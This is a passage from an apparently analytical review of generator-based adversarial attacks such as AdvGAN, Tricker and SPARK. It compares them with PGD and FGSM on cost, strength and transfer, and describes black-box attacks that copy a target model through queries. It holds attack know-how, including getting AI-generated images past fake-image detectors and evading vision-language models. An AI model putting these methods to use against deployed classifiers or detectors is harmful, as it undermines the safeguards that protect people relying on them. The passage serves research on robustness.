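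AdvGAN may have done poorly on ImageNet because its perturbations were too small. If the L2 figures are norms for the whole image on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, its typical change was 1.28 / √270,000, or about 0.0025 per value. That is less than one step of an 8-bit image and a quarter of what Xiao and colleagues allowed. The hinge loss could be the cause, because a fixed L2 budget c permits a change about 19 times smaller per value when spread over 270,000 values instead of MNIST's 784. Mzoughi and colleagues enlarged the generator for ImageNet but otherwise kept each tool's default settings, so nobody may have adjusted c or β to the larger image. Training could also have gone badly. Either way, the 32% probably reflects a lack of careful tuning more than a limit on what such a generator can do. Generators can work on large images, since ATNs reached up to 92.1% on ImageNet in targeted attacks,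 though with no bound on the perturbation.

### What the discriminator adds

To find out which parts of the objective mattered, Xiao and colleagues trained two simpler versions on MNIST, under the same bound of 0.3:

| Loss for training the generator | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Fooling loss + L2 norm of the perturbation | 86.2% |
| Fooling loss + hinge loss | 91.1% |
| Fooling loss + hinge loss + GAN loss (full AdvGAN) | 98.3% |

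Replacing the plain L2 norm with the hinge adds 4.9 points, which makes sense because the hinge does not penalise changes within the budget. The discriminator adds another 7.2 points, which is harder to explain. If the generator perfectly minimised the sum of the fooling and hinge losses on the training images, giving it another goal could not lower that sum.

The gain must therefore come from somewhere else. The discriminator might make training easier or help the generator cope with images outside the training set. The loss weights may also differ, since Xiao and colleagues write the simpler losses without α or β. A different balance between fooling the classifier and keeping the perturbation small could raise the success rate without a discriminator. They report one figure for each version and no variation between training runs, so it's hard to tell these explanations apart.

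The 86.2% is also not a result for ATNs. Xiao and colleagues call the loss behind it similar to Baluja and Fischer's, but it lacks the reranking. AdvGAN and the perturbation-only ATN differ in how they define fooling and how they penalise size, as well as in the discriminator, so comparing their published results wouldn't isolate the discriminator's effect. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, presents the discriminator as the difference between them. *AdvGAN++* (2019) reports higher success rates than AdvGAN, but it also has a discriminator, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect either.

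Xiao and colleagues said they used a discriminator to make the altered images realistic, and they tested this on people. They showed 50 online workers pairs of pictures, each containing one of the 100 competition images and its altered version. Workers saw each pair for two seconds, then chose the more realistic picture. In 500 choices, they picked the altered picture 49.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. If the choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 45% to 54%, so workers had at most a slight preference for the originals.

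This is good evidence that the alterations were hard to notice, but weak evidence that the discriminator made them so, because no pixel had changed by more than 0.01. PGD under the same bound might well have scored about 50% too. Xiao and colleagues didn't show workers images from another attack, or from a generator trained without the discriminator, so their study can't separate the discriminator's effect from that of the bound.

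*Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) argues that a discriminator is redundant as long as the perturbations are tiny. A person may still be able to tell apart images that a discriminator network can't. The discriminator also makes it harder for training to converge, which often results in poor image quality or a weak attack. The proposed method drops the discriminator and uses one decoder to produce a perturbation, another to produce a saliency map, and an explicit limit on the perturbation's size.

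An experiment on face recognition partly supports this. *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition* (2021) reports a success rate of 0.96 with a discriminator and 0.98 without one, at a medium limit on pixel changes. The paper also calls this a reduction of 0.02, so it is unclear which version did better, but the difference is small either way. Without the discriminator, each pass through the training data took 15 minutes instead of 20, and training was stable enough for a learning rate ten times higher. However, the results got worse quickly as the limit on pixel changes increased.

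That pattern would be expected if the discriminator and the perturbation bound partly duplicate each other. A tight bound already rules out most unrealistic images, so the discriminator matters more when the bound is loose enough to allow them. A defender who trains a classifier against every perturbation within a small ε doesn't need the perturbations to look natural, and could probably omit the discriminator to save time.

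Even where the discriminator can help, it doesn't guarantee the most natural images. In the comparison by Mzoughi and colleagues, AdvGAN had the lowest LPIPS on MNIST, but DeepHunter did better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. DeepHunter has no discriminator and searches for failures by mutating images, such as by changing their brightness or geometry. On ImageNet, its changes were almost ten times larger than AdvGAN's in L2 norm (12.26 against 1.28), but its LPIPS was lower (0.22 against 0.30). A brightness shift can change every pixel without looking strange, so a small L2 norm is not a reliable sign of a natural image either.

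The clearest case for using a discriminator comes from text, which has no obvious equivalent of a pixel bound. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) trained a generator, with and without discriminators, to write film reviews that a sentiment classifier would misclassify. Validity here is the share of generated reviews that count as genuine adversarial examples. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

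| Reviews | Discriminators | Attack success rate | Perplexity | Validity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT | Yes | 90.2% | 2.79 | 75% |
| RT | No | 94.1% | 7.32 | 15% |
| IMDB | Yes | 93.9% | 2.88 | 73% |
| IMDB | No | 94.3% | 7.41 | 12% |

Without discriminators, the generator learned that the easiest way to produce a positive review that the classifier would label negative was to add a few negative words such as "bad". This counted as a success, even though the review had become negative and the classifier had labelled it correctly. The discriminators made this harder by keeping the generated text close to real reviews of the intended kind. They also lowered the measured success rate slightly, as the discriminator apparently did for faces, so AdvGAN's MNIST experiment is the only one of the three in which the success rate rose, by 7.2 points.

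## When the training cost pays for itself

A trained generator produces an adversarial example for each new input very quickly, but training it can take hours. FGSM and PGD need no training, so an attacker with only a few inputs will usually finish sooner with one of them. The generator saves time overall only if the attacker uses it on enough inputs.

### The break-even point

Let T be the time it takes to train the generator, g the time the generator takes to attack one input, and a the time a per-input attack takes. For N inputs, the totals are

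```
generator            T + N·g
per-input attack     N·a
```

These are equal when T = N(a − g), which gives the break-even point:

```
N* = T / (a − g)
```

The break-even point is the training time divided by the time saved per input, rounded up to a whole number. A generator that takes an hour to train and saves two seconds per input breaks even after 1,800 inputs. If the generator takes as long per input as the attack it replaces, it never breaks even. If it takes almost no time per input, it saves about half the total time at twice the break-even point and about 90% at ten times.

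When g is tiny, N* is roughly T/a, the number of inputs the attacker could have attacked during training. We can estimate this roughly without published times. Suppose training makes E passes over n examples, and the per-input attack takes K steps. Each training example needs at least one forward and one backward pass through the target model, and so does each step of the attack. The break-even point is therefore at least about nE/K. It will be higher in practice, because training also runs the generator forwards and backwards.

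Baronov and colleagues report that their time-series generator attacks faster than iterated FGSM, but they give no training time. Their attacks typically stopped improving after 10 to 100 passes through the training data. On their largest dataset, with 613 training series, 100 passes would take 61,300 gradients from the target. Ten-step iterated FGSM could attack 6,130 series with that many gradients, but the test set has only 370. Even with ten passes, the generator would have to attack at least 613 series to break even, so it probably used more computation than it saved in the experiment.

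### A measured case

Awad and colleagues measured both the effort of training Tricker, their generator for getting AI-made images past detectors, and the effort it saves afterwards. They used four detectors (GramNet, RINE, D³ and SPAI) and images from five sources (BigGAN, VQDM, VAR and two versions of Stable Diffusion). For each of the 20 combinations, they trained a separate Tricker on 4,000 images and tested it on 2,000 others. They used no discriminator, and the loss had one term for fooling the frozen detector and another for keeping the altered image close to the original.

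Before any attack, the detector's average recall, the share of AI-made images it flags as fake, was 90.36%. Tricker reduced it to 0.71%. MIG and MuMoDIG, two per-image attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, reduced it to 1.56% and 0.35% respectively.

All three attacks therefore succeeded almost every time when aimed directly at the detector, so it is reasonable to compare the time they took. Their constraints differed, though, because Tricker had a penalty on the average change instead of a fixed bound. Its images were closer to the originals on average, with an LPIPS of 0.04 against 0.19 for MIG and 0.15 for MuMoDIG, but on GramNet the order was reversed.

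These are the costs on a single GPU, averaged over the five image sources:

| Detector | Tricker training | MIG, per image | Break-even against MIG | MuMoDIG, per image | Break-even against MuMoDIG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 s | 608 images | 5.55 s | 1,730 images |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 s | 1,296 images | 2.16 s | 4,693 images |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 s | 1,322 images | 2.35 s | 4,998 images |
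| GramNet | 0.8 hours | 0.37 s | 7,956 images | 0.49 s | 5,954 images |

Once trained, Tricker takes about 0.0132 seconds per image whichever detector it trained against. For D³, training lasted 32.8 passes on average, at 292 seconds each, so the break-even point against MIG is

```
N* = (292 × 32.8) / (15.78 − 0.0132)  =  9,577.6 / 15.7668  =  607.5,  or 608 images
```

Tricker takes the least time to train against GramNet, but its break-even points are highest there. GramNet is a small network, so MIG runs about 43 times faster on it than on D³. Tricker trains only about 3.4 times faster, probably because each training step also runs Tricker itself, which takes just as long whatever the detector's size. A generator is therefore most useful against a large, slow target.

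For the 2,000 test images from one source, MIG would take 8.8 hours on D³, while Tricker would take 2.7 hours including training. On GramNet, MuMoDIG would finish in 16 minutes and Tricker in 48.

Much of Tricker's training improved the look of the images more than the success rate. In a trial on RINE with BigGAN images, a lightly penalised Tricker fooled the detector nearly 99% of the time by the third pass. The full RINE runs lasted 43.8 passes on average. Stopping after three would cut training to under 12 minutes and lower the break-even point against MIG from 1,296 images to 89, but the alterations would be easier to see.

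MIG and MuMoDIG are also slow attacks to compare against. Both are designed to transfer to other models, and they compute gradients at several points along a path for each step. An attacker with full access to the detector doesn't need this. Awad and colleagues found that PGD reduced average recall to 2.9%, and to zero on every detector except RINE. They don't report how long PGD took, but by the rough nE/K estimate, Tricker would need at least 4,000 × 32.8 / 40 = 3,280 images to make up for its training time against 40-step PGD on D³, more than five times as many as against MIG.

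### From a few hundred inputs to 72 million

The choice of rival attack matters even more for AdvGAN. Xiao and colleagues list the time each method needs to attack 1,000 inputs. They note that AdvGAN also needs training time, but not how much, so the last column assumes one hour:

| Attack | Time for 1,000 inputs | AdvGAN's break-even point after one hour of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvGAN | under 0.01 s | – |
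| FGSM | 0.06 s | about 72 million inputs |
| Optimisation (Carlini-Wagner) | over 3 hours | at most about 330 inputs |

Suppose training the generator takes an hour, or 3,600 seconds. Optimisation takes at least 10.8 seconds per input, so AdvGAN would make up the training time after about 333 inputs (3,600 / 10.8). FGSM takes only 0.00006 seconds per input, and AdvGAN saves about 0.00005 of that, so making up the hour would take about 72 million inputs (3,600 / 0.00005). The published times are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 55 to 80 million. MNIST has only 70,000 images. FGSM could attack all 72 million inputs in 72 minutes, so few attackers would save time by training a generator to replace it.

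They might still want one because FGSM is a weak attack. PGD is a more useful comparison, but it isn't in the table. If each PGD step takes as long as FGSM, a 40-step attack takes 0.0024 seconds per input and AdvGAN breaks even after about 1.5 million inputs. The figure for optimisation also depends on the settings. Carlini and Wagner found that a tenth of their usual number of steps was nearly always enough, which would raise the break-even point to about 3,300 inputs.

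Larger targets again favour the generator. If training again takes an hour, the times Deb and colleagues measured on face recognition imply that their generator would make up its training time after about 180,000 faces compared with FGSM and 307 compared with PGD.

The generator's running time can matter too. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators to attack both image classifiers and segmentation models, which label every pixel. Their generator took 0.28 milliseconds per image against the Inception-v3 classifier. For street scenes of 1,024 × 512 pixels, one generator design took 133 milliseconds and another took 336. FGSM needs only one forward and one backward pass through the segmentation model. If that took less than 336 milliseconds, the slower generator would never make up for its training time, however many images the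 attacker had.

These times are hard to compare. The slower generator took about 1,200 times as long on a street scene as the classifier attack did on its images, but a street scene has only about six times as many pixels as Inception-v3's usual input, so image size alone can't explain the difference. Poursaeed and colleagues may have timed the two tasks differently, perhaps by processing images in batches for one of them. They give no training times, so their generators' break-even points are unknown.

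Counting arithmetic operations avoids some of these problems. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) counted them in *Beyond Random Starts* for SPARK, a generator that attacks vision-language models, which can describe pictures in words. SPARK trains on three image encoders that the attacker controls, so it is a black-box attack, but the same cost equation applies. Training took 13.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. PRAFAttack, the per-image attack they compared it with, needs 57 × 10¹² operations per image with the same three encoders, so it could attack about 230,000 images with the operations used to train SPARK. With a larger set of five encoders, it could attack about 14,700.

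SPARK alone succeeds less often than PRAFAttack, so these figures don't compare equally strong attacks. It can also provide PRAFAttack's starting point. With five encoders, 100 steps from that starting point worked about as well as 300 steps from a random one. The saving is the cost of 200 steps, minus a little for running SPARK:

```
N* = 13.1 × 10¹⁸ / ( (893.3 − 297.8 − 0.37) × 10¹² )  ≈  22,000 images
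```

This is far more than Tricker's 608, mainly because SPARK trained on 8.2 million samples and Tricker on about 131,000, counting repeats. More than half of SPARK's estimated training compute went to running the generator, so smaller encoders would reduce the total by less than half.

### What the equation leaves out

**Failed and discarded runs.** The equation counts only one successful training run, but an attacker may need several to find settings that work. Awad and colleagues tried three network designs and several weights for the image-quality term, and their break-even points leave out these trials. If an attacker needed six runs of equal length to get one good generator for D³, the break-even point against MIG would rise from 608 images to 3,645. Settings that work for one target may work for others, though, which would spread the search time over several targets.

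A finished generator can also fail on some inputs. Suppose the attacker still has access to the target and reruns the per-input attack on the share q that failed. The break-even point becomes

```
N* = T / ( (1 − q)·a − g )
```

For Tricker, the failure rate q averages below 1% and hardly affects the break-even point. In the ImageNet test by Mzoughi and colleagues, AdvGAN failed on 68% of images, which would roughly triple the break-even point. An attacker who has lost access to the target can't rerun the failed images.

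An untargeted attack needs only one generator, but a targeted attack may need one for every class the attacker wants, and each has to save enough time to make up for its own training. If each AdvGAN generator takes an hour to train, as assumed, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks on one machine. Even if the alternative were an optimisation attack, the attacker would need over 300,000 inputs to recover that time.

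A conditional generator avoids most of this training by taking the desired class as an additional input. In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) trained single-class generators for 120,000 iterations each. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes that way would take 120 million iterations. Their conditional generator took 280,000 and succeeded over 98% of the time against the classifiers it trained on. That is about 2.3 times as many as a single-class generator, so it should save training time once the attacker wants three or more classes.

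Conditional generators can still take days to train. *Dual-Flow* (2025) recommends them because training one generator per class takes too much computation, but *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) measured training times of 72.5, 205 and 276.8 hours for three designs covering 200 ImageNet classes on the same type of GPU. If optimisation takes 10.8 seconds per input, the fastest design to train would break even after about 24,000 inputs and the slowest after about 92,000. These estimates are rough because the optimisation time comes from older work on other targets. The fastest design takes a picture of the desired class as input, so the attacker can choose a class that wasn't in the training data without retraining.

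Changing the perturbation bound usually means training again. Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK with a bound of 16/255, then tried shrinking or clipping its perturbations to fit a bound of 8/255. Neither method succeeded more than 5.3% of the time. A version trained at 8/255 succeeded 22.1% of the time, about the same as PRAFAttack at that bound.

If a new version of the target requires a new generator, the old generator has to save more time than its training took before the target is updated. With weekly updates, an attacker would need to process at least 87 images a day for Tricker to save time over MIG on D³, or 851 a day to save time over MuMoDIG on GramNet. Continuing to train the old generator might be much quicker than starting again, but it would still require gradients from the new version. Adversarial training is the extreme case, because the classifier changes with every weight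 update.

The equation gives an hour of preparation the same weight as an hour during the attack, but the attacker may care much more about one than the other. For 100 images on D³, well below the break-even point, MIG takes about 26 minutes, while Tricker takes 2.7 hours to train and then 1.3 seconds to attack all 100. If the images arrive without warning and the attacker has to respond at once, Tricker could still be the better choice.

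## How strong a generated attack is beside one computed for each input

A trained generator may fool the target less often than PGD, because it produces every perturbation with one fixed set of weights, whereas PGD runs a new search for each image.

### The strength gap

The strength gap is the average loss under the best possible attack on each input, minus the average loss under the best single generator:

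```
gap  =  average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ]
        −  max over G of [ average over x of L(x + G(x)) ]
```

L is the target's loss for the true label, and G can be any generator of a given design whose output stays within the same bound ε. As with universal perturbations, the gap is never negative, because G(x) is itself one of the permitted changes δ. It can't raise the loss on any input by more than the best δ does, so it can't do so on average either.

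The same argument works for error rates if L is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. So no generator can cause errors on more inputs than the ideal per-input attack can under the same bound.

The inequality applies only when the two attacks share a bound. It doesn't cover Tricker, for example, which reduced recall further than PGD did but had no fixed bound.

PGD is also only an approximation to the ideal attack, so a generator can beat PGD without contradicting the proof. A trained generator can fall short by more than the gap, because training may not find the best weights and the generator may do worse on new inputs than on its training set.

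The gap depends on which generators are allowed. If G could be any function, it could be a lookup table containing the best perturbation for every possible image, and the gap would be zero. The practical question is how small a network of reasonable size can make the gap.

### A linear model has no gap

Suppose a model has two input features and computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ plus a constant. It puts an input in the positive class if the score is above zero. The attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1. To push a positive input towards the negative class, the attacker should lower x₁ by 0.1 and raise x₂ by 0.1, which changes the score by

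```
2 × (−0.1)  −  1 × (+0.1)  =  −0.3
```

The calculation doesn't involve x, so the same shift is best for every positive input. An input that scores 0.2 drops to −0.1, and the model gets it wrong. An input that scores 0.5 drops only to 0.2, so no attack within the bound can change its class. The best shift for negative inputs is the reverse, which raises the score by 0.3.

A generator can therefore match the ideal attack on every input with only two stored patterns and a way to tell which class the input belongs to. A universal perturbation can't do this, because a pattern that lowers the scores of positive inputs also lowers the scores of negative inputs, which makes the negative inputs harder to misclassify.

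Haldar and Song derive the same result for linear and logistic regression, where the best attack takes only a few constant values.

### Why nonlinear models differ

In a nonlinear model, the best direction can change from one input to the next, sometimes abruptly. Suppose there is one feature x, the loss is x², and the bound is again 0.1. The best attack moves x away from zero, so it adds 0.1 if x is positive and subtracts 0.1 if x is negative, with a jump at x = 0.

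Standard neural networks compute continuous functions, so they can't reproduce the jump. A generator could output −0.1 up to x = −0.01, rise steadily to +0.1 at x = 0.01 and stay there. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 1% of them get a weaker perturbation than they should. Larger weights can narrow this interval but can't remove it.

An image classifier can have many such boundaries in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the best perturbation also varies between them. The generator has to fit all of this with one set of weights, while PGD computes new gradients for each input.

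### What Haldar and Song prove

Haldar and Song prove that, under certain conditions, a neural network can approximate a strong per-input attack as closely as desired. That attack moves the input continuously in the direction of the loss gradient. If the input reaches the edge of the permitted region, it slides along the edge for as long as the loss keeps rising, and the point where it stops is the adversarial example. PGD approximates this path with a series of finite steps, and FGSM with a single step.

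Inputs that climb towards the same peak form a region. Within a region the attack varies smoothly, but it can jump at the border, as in the example above. Haldar and Song show that a network with about

```
η^(−d/ω)   non-zero weights
```

is enough to match the attack to within an error η, except on a small set of inputs near the borders. Here d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary, and ω measures how smooth the attack is within each region.

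Halving the error therefore takes 2^(d/ω) times as many weights. With ω = 1, that is 4 times as many for two-dimensional data and about a million times as many for 20-dimensional data. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so a much smaller generator may work well in practice.

The theorem assumes that the loss surface is smooth almost everywhere and has a finite number of peaks, valleys and saddle points, all separated by at least the perturbation bound. These conditions would be hard to check for a large image classifier.

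Haldar and Song prove only that the climbing attack ends at a local maximum, although they also call it the best possible attack. If an input is just to the right of a local minimum of the loss, the attack moves it right, even if the loss gets higher on the left within the bound. The theorem therefore shows that a large enough generator can imitate an idealised PGD with tiny steps, which may be weaker than the ideal attack in the definition of the gap.

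It also doesn't show that training will find the right weights. A second theorem assumes training comes very close to the optimum and describes how much data the generator needs. With n training examples, the shortfall in average loss shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/(2+r)), where r must exceed d/ω. If r is about 20, the rate is n^(−1/11), so halving the bound on the shortfall takes about 2,000 times as many examples.

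Haldar and Song used four sets of points in the plane (circles, moon, streaks and polynomials) with a bound of 0.2. They trained an attack network alongside a classifier and compared it with PGD, which took 50 steps from each of ten starting points and kept the best result. The attack network caused about as many errors as PGD on moon but fewer on circles and streaks. On streaks, against a classifier hardened with PGD, the attack network raised the loss only about as much as FGSM did.

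A difference remained even on two-dimensional data, which should be the easiest case. Part of it may come from how the attacks were designed. The network learned to raise the loss, while PGD stopped on each point as soon as the classifier got it wrong, which favours PGD when attacks are compared by the number of errors they cause.

In further experiments on two regression datasets, the attack network was stronger than PGD at larger bounds, so PGD must have fallen short of the ideal attack there, possibly because 50 steps of 0.01 were too few to cover a large permitted region.

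### A wider generator closes most of the gap

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, tested how much generator size matters. They trained four generators for 200,000 iterations each against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with fixed weights, under an L-infinity bound of 8/256. Each generator's last layer outputs values between −1 and 1, which they multiplied by the bound to keep the perturbation within it.

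Two of the generators read the image and differ only in width. Another receives random noise, and the last receives only the image's true label. The table also includes FGSM and ten-step PGD, which they ran on the same classifier:

| Attack | What it uses for each image | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 91.59% |
| FGSM | One gradient from the target | 57.31% |
| Noise generator | Random numbers | 45.27% |
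| Narrow generator (8 filters) | The image | 31.07% |
| Label generator | The true label | 11.17% |
| Wide generator (64 filters) | The image | 6.08% |
| PGD | Ten gradients from the target | 1.32% |

The wide generator has eight times as many filters in each layer as the narrow one, and therefore roughly 64 times as many weights. The extra width reduces the gap with PGD from about 30 percentage points to about 5, so most of the narrow generator's shortfall came from its size. It's unclear whether a still larger generator would close the remaining gap, because Wang and Yu tried only these two widths.

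The table also gives bounds on the gap between the wide generator and the ideal attack. PGD leaves an accuracy of 1.32%, so the ideal attack must leave between 0% and 1.32%. The wide generator is therefore between 4.8 and 6.1 points short of it. This gap is measured in accuracy instead of loss, but accuracy is probably the more useful measure for an attacker.

The label generator can produce only ten patterns, one per class, yet it does much better than the narrow generator, which receives the whole image. This resembles the linear model, where the attacker needed only one pattern per class. Much of this classifier's weakness seems to be shared by all the images in a class. The comparison is a little unfair to the narrow generator, which has to infer the class from the image.

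A generated attack can be stronger than one computed for each input. FGSM does worse than all four generators, including the one that receives only noise. Although FGSM computes a gradient for the image it attacks, its single long step approximates the ideal attack so poorly that patterns unrelated to the image work better.

### How AdvGAN beat PGD on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues released an MNIST classifier hardened with adversarial training and publicly challenged others to attack it within an L-infinity bound of 0.3. Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN reduced its accuracy to 88.93%, while PGD reduced it only to 93.66%.

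On the 10,000 MNIST test images, this means AdvGAN fooled the classifier on at least 473 images where PGD failed to find a successful perturbation, even though one existed.

Xiao and colleagues don't report how many steps PGD took or how often they restarted it. PGD left an accuracy of 93.66% with cross-entropy and 93.79% with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, so the choice of loss probably doesn't explain the weak result. Mądry and colleagues had reported an accuracy of just over 89% for their best MNIST model under their strongest attacks. AdvGAN's advantage over a well-run per-input attack would have been much smaller.

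Croce and Hein later attacked the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues with more carefully designed methods. One is Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation bound. If fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. In their tests, PGD with any fixed step size tended to level off early at a lower loss.

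These are the accuracies left by the attacks in both papers:

| Attack | Who ran it | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | Xiao and colleagues | 95.23% |
| PGD | Xiao and colleagues | 93.66% |
| Optimisation (Carlini-Wagner) | Xiao and colleagues | 91.69% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss, one run | Croce and Hein | 90.57% |
| Auto-PGD, scale-free margin loss, five restarts | Croce and Hein | 89.75% |
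| AdvGAN | Xiao and colleagues | 88.93% |
| Square Attack | Croce and Hein | 88.56% |
| AutoAttack (best of four attacks on each image) | Croce and Hein | 88.50% |

AutoAttack beats AdvGAN by 0.43 points, or 43 images, but the two attacks may not have been run on the same model. According to the contest's page, *mnist challenge* (2017), the organisers kept one model secret during the contest and released it in October 2017. AdvGAN's 88.93% is for the public model. If Croce and Hein attacked the other one, differences between the models could easily explain a gap this small.

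Poor settings for PGD can't be the whole explanation, because AdvGAN also did better than both versions of Auto-PGD. The most successful single attack in the table, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It makes random changes to the image, keeps the ones that help, and submits up to 5,000 altered versions to the classifier. Square Attack was the best single attack, or tied for best, on all nine defended MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested.

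This suggests that the gradient at an individual image is often a poor guide for attacking these models. AdvGAN also learns from gradients, but it combines them over many images. It may have learned a perturbation pattern from some digits that also works on others, even where their own gradients point elsewhere. If so, using the same weights for every input can help an attack as well as limit it.

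AdvGAN may also have had more attempts at each image than PGD. Xiao and colleagues mostly used it as a targeted attack. If they trained a generator for each wrong digit and counted an image as a success if any of them succeeded, AdvGAN had nine tries at each image, and a fair comparison would give PGD nine as well.

### Generators that take several passes

PGD gets much of its strength from taking many steps, and a generator can do something similar by running several times on the same image. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, found that AdvGAN's perturbations grow quickly if its output is simply fed back in, because the generator treats each altered image as a new original. Their generator therefore receives both the current image and the original x₀:

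```
xₜ  =  clip( xₜ₋₁ + G(xₜ₋₁, x₀) )        for t = 1, …, T
```

As in AdvGAN, the training loss rewards fooling the target and the discriminator. It also penalises the size of the change made in each pass and the total distance from the original.

A generator run T times is still a single function of the original image, so the inequality still applies if its total change stays within the bound. Extra passes can bring it closer to the ideal attack in strength but cannot make it stronger. They also provide less information than extra PGD steps, because later passes receive no new feedback from the target.

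Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra passes can help. After training on ResNet-50, an image classifier, PAR-AdvGAN fooled seven other models 48.2%, 55.6% and 63.8% of the time on average, as the perturbations grew from small to large. AdvGAN fooled them 22.8%, 27.7% and 17.3% of the time with perturbations of about the same size. PAR-AdvGAN was tested only on models other than the one it trained against, so these results don't directly measure the gap in strength between generated attacks and those computed for each input.

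AdvGAN's drop from 27.7% to 17.3% is suspicious. An attack that is allowed larger changes can still make smaller ones, so a well-trained generator shouldn't get so much worse. Some of PAR-AdvGAN's advantage may come from AdvGAN runs that went badly. When both were trained on another classifier, Inception-ResNet-v2, AdvGAN beat PAR-AdvGAN at the largest perturbation level, by 73.7% to 57.2%.

The results for ViT-B/16, a transformer, also seem to contain an error. At the smallest perturbation level, AdvGAN and a per-input attack called DI-FGSM have identical success rates on all eight target models, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

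The extra passes take time, but Zhang and colleagues left AdvGAN out of their speed comparison, so the increase has to be estimated. In attacks on Inception-v3, PAR-AdvGAN processed 335.5 images per second, FGSM 176.5 and PGD 5.5, or about 3, 5.7 and 182 milliseconds per image respectively. Even if a single pass took no time, the extra passes would raise the break-even point against PGD by less than 2%, but they could roughly double it against FGSM.

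Training probably adds more computation. For each batch of images, Zhang and colleagues run all T passes and update the generator at least once after each. With ten passes, a batch needs at least ten times as many gradients from the target as it would with one. Unless the generator can learn from fewer batches, its break-even point rises by a similar factor.

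## Attacking models the generator was never trained on

Training a generator takes gradients, but most deployed models return only an answer. An attacker who can submit inputs and read the answers can train a model to imitate the target, then train the generator against that model. An attacker who can't query the target has to train the generator against a surrogate and rely on the resulting examples also fooling the target.

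### Copying the target through queries

Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of copying a target b for AdvGAN. In static distillation, the attacker makes the copy once:

1. Collect images that the target did not train on, submit each one and record the target's output b(x).
2. Train a copy f to produce the same outputs, by minimising the cross-entropy between f(x) and b(x).
3. Freeze the copy and train AdvGAN against it, with the same three losses as in the grey-box setting.

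In dynamic distillation, the attacker keeps correcting the copy while the generator trains. Each iteration has two steps:

1. Hold the copy fixed and update the generator and discriminator against it.
2. Hold the generator fixed, submit its altered images to the target, and update the copy to minimise

```
average of  H( f(x), b(x) )   +   average of  H( f(x + G(x)), b(x + G(x)) )
```

H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the copy's probabilities match the target's. The copy therefore has to match the target on the generator's latest output as well as on ordinary images.

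These are the success rates on the five undefended classifiers, in percent, with the grey-box results for comparison:

| | MNIST model A | MNIST model B | MNIST model C | CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet-34 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey-box | 97.9 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 94.7 | 99.3 |
| Dynamic distillation | 93.4 | 90.1 | 94.0 | 78.5 | 81.8 |
| Static distillation | 30.7 | 66.6 | 87.3 | 10.3 | 13.3 |

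The copy had the same architecture as MNIST model C, which probably explains why static distillation did so much better on C than on A. On CIFAR-10, static distillation may have achieved almost nothing. The dataset has ten equally common classes, so about 10% of unaltered images already belong to the target class. If Xiao and colleagues included those images in the count, leaving every image unaltered would give a success rate close to the reported 10.3%.

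Dynamic distillation comes within 4 to 7 points of the grey-box attack on MNIST and within 16 to 18 points on CIFAR-10.

### Why queries on altered images help

A static copy is trained to match the target's predictions on ordinary images, but not on altered ones. The generator's training rewards any alteration that fools the copy, including those that work only because the copy differs from the target.

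Suppose the generator alters a 7 so that the copy assigns probability 0.90 to 2 and 0.08 to 7, while the target still assigns 0.95 to 7 and 0.05 to 2. Under static distillation, the fooling loss for this image is already zero, so it no longer pushes the generator to find a different change. Under dynamic distillation, the attacker submits the image to the target and sees that the two models disagree. The copy's cross-entropy is about 2.4 on this image, compared with about 0.06 on an ordinary 7 to which the target assigns 0.99 and the copy 0.98. The altered image therefore dominates the copy's next update, the copy learns to classify it as a 7, and the generator has to find a change that works on the corrected copy.

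This black-box attack still depends on transferability, although Xiao and colleagues say it doesn't. The gradients come from the copy, so every successful example has to transfer from the copy to the target. The queries make transfer more likely by keeping the two models similar on the kind of examples the generator produces.

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) had used a similar loop against malware detectors a year earlier. The generator trained against a substitute detector, which learned from the real detector's outputs on the generated examples. Detection rates fell to about 2% or less for all six kinds of detector tested, including decision trees, which have no gradients to attack directly. The detectors received lists of program features, which are easier to alter than working programs.

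### How many queries it takes

Xiao and colleagues don't report how many queries they made, so it's hard to judge how practical the attack is. The attacker can store the target's outputs for the original images, but the altered images change whenever the generator does, so each pass through the data needs new queries. With 10,000 images, static distillation takes 10,000 queries, and dynamic distillation with 50 passes would take another 500,000. This could be expensive if the service charges for queries, or slow if it limits their rate, and its owner might notice half a million slightly distorted images. Like the training, though, the queries only have to be done once.

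AdvGAN's best-known black-box result has the same gap. In the MNIST challenge, the black-box version reduced a hardened classifier's accuracy to 92.76%, the lowest of any black-box attack submitted at the time. The grey-box version had reduced accuracy to 88.93%, possibly on a different model. Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they copied the classifier for this test, or whether they could query it.

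### Why a generator might transfer better

An attacker who relies on transfer already has full access to the surrogate model, so using a generator does not reduce the access they need. A generator may, however, be faster than a per-input attack and produce examples that transfer better.

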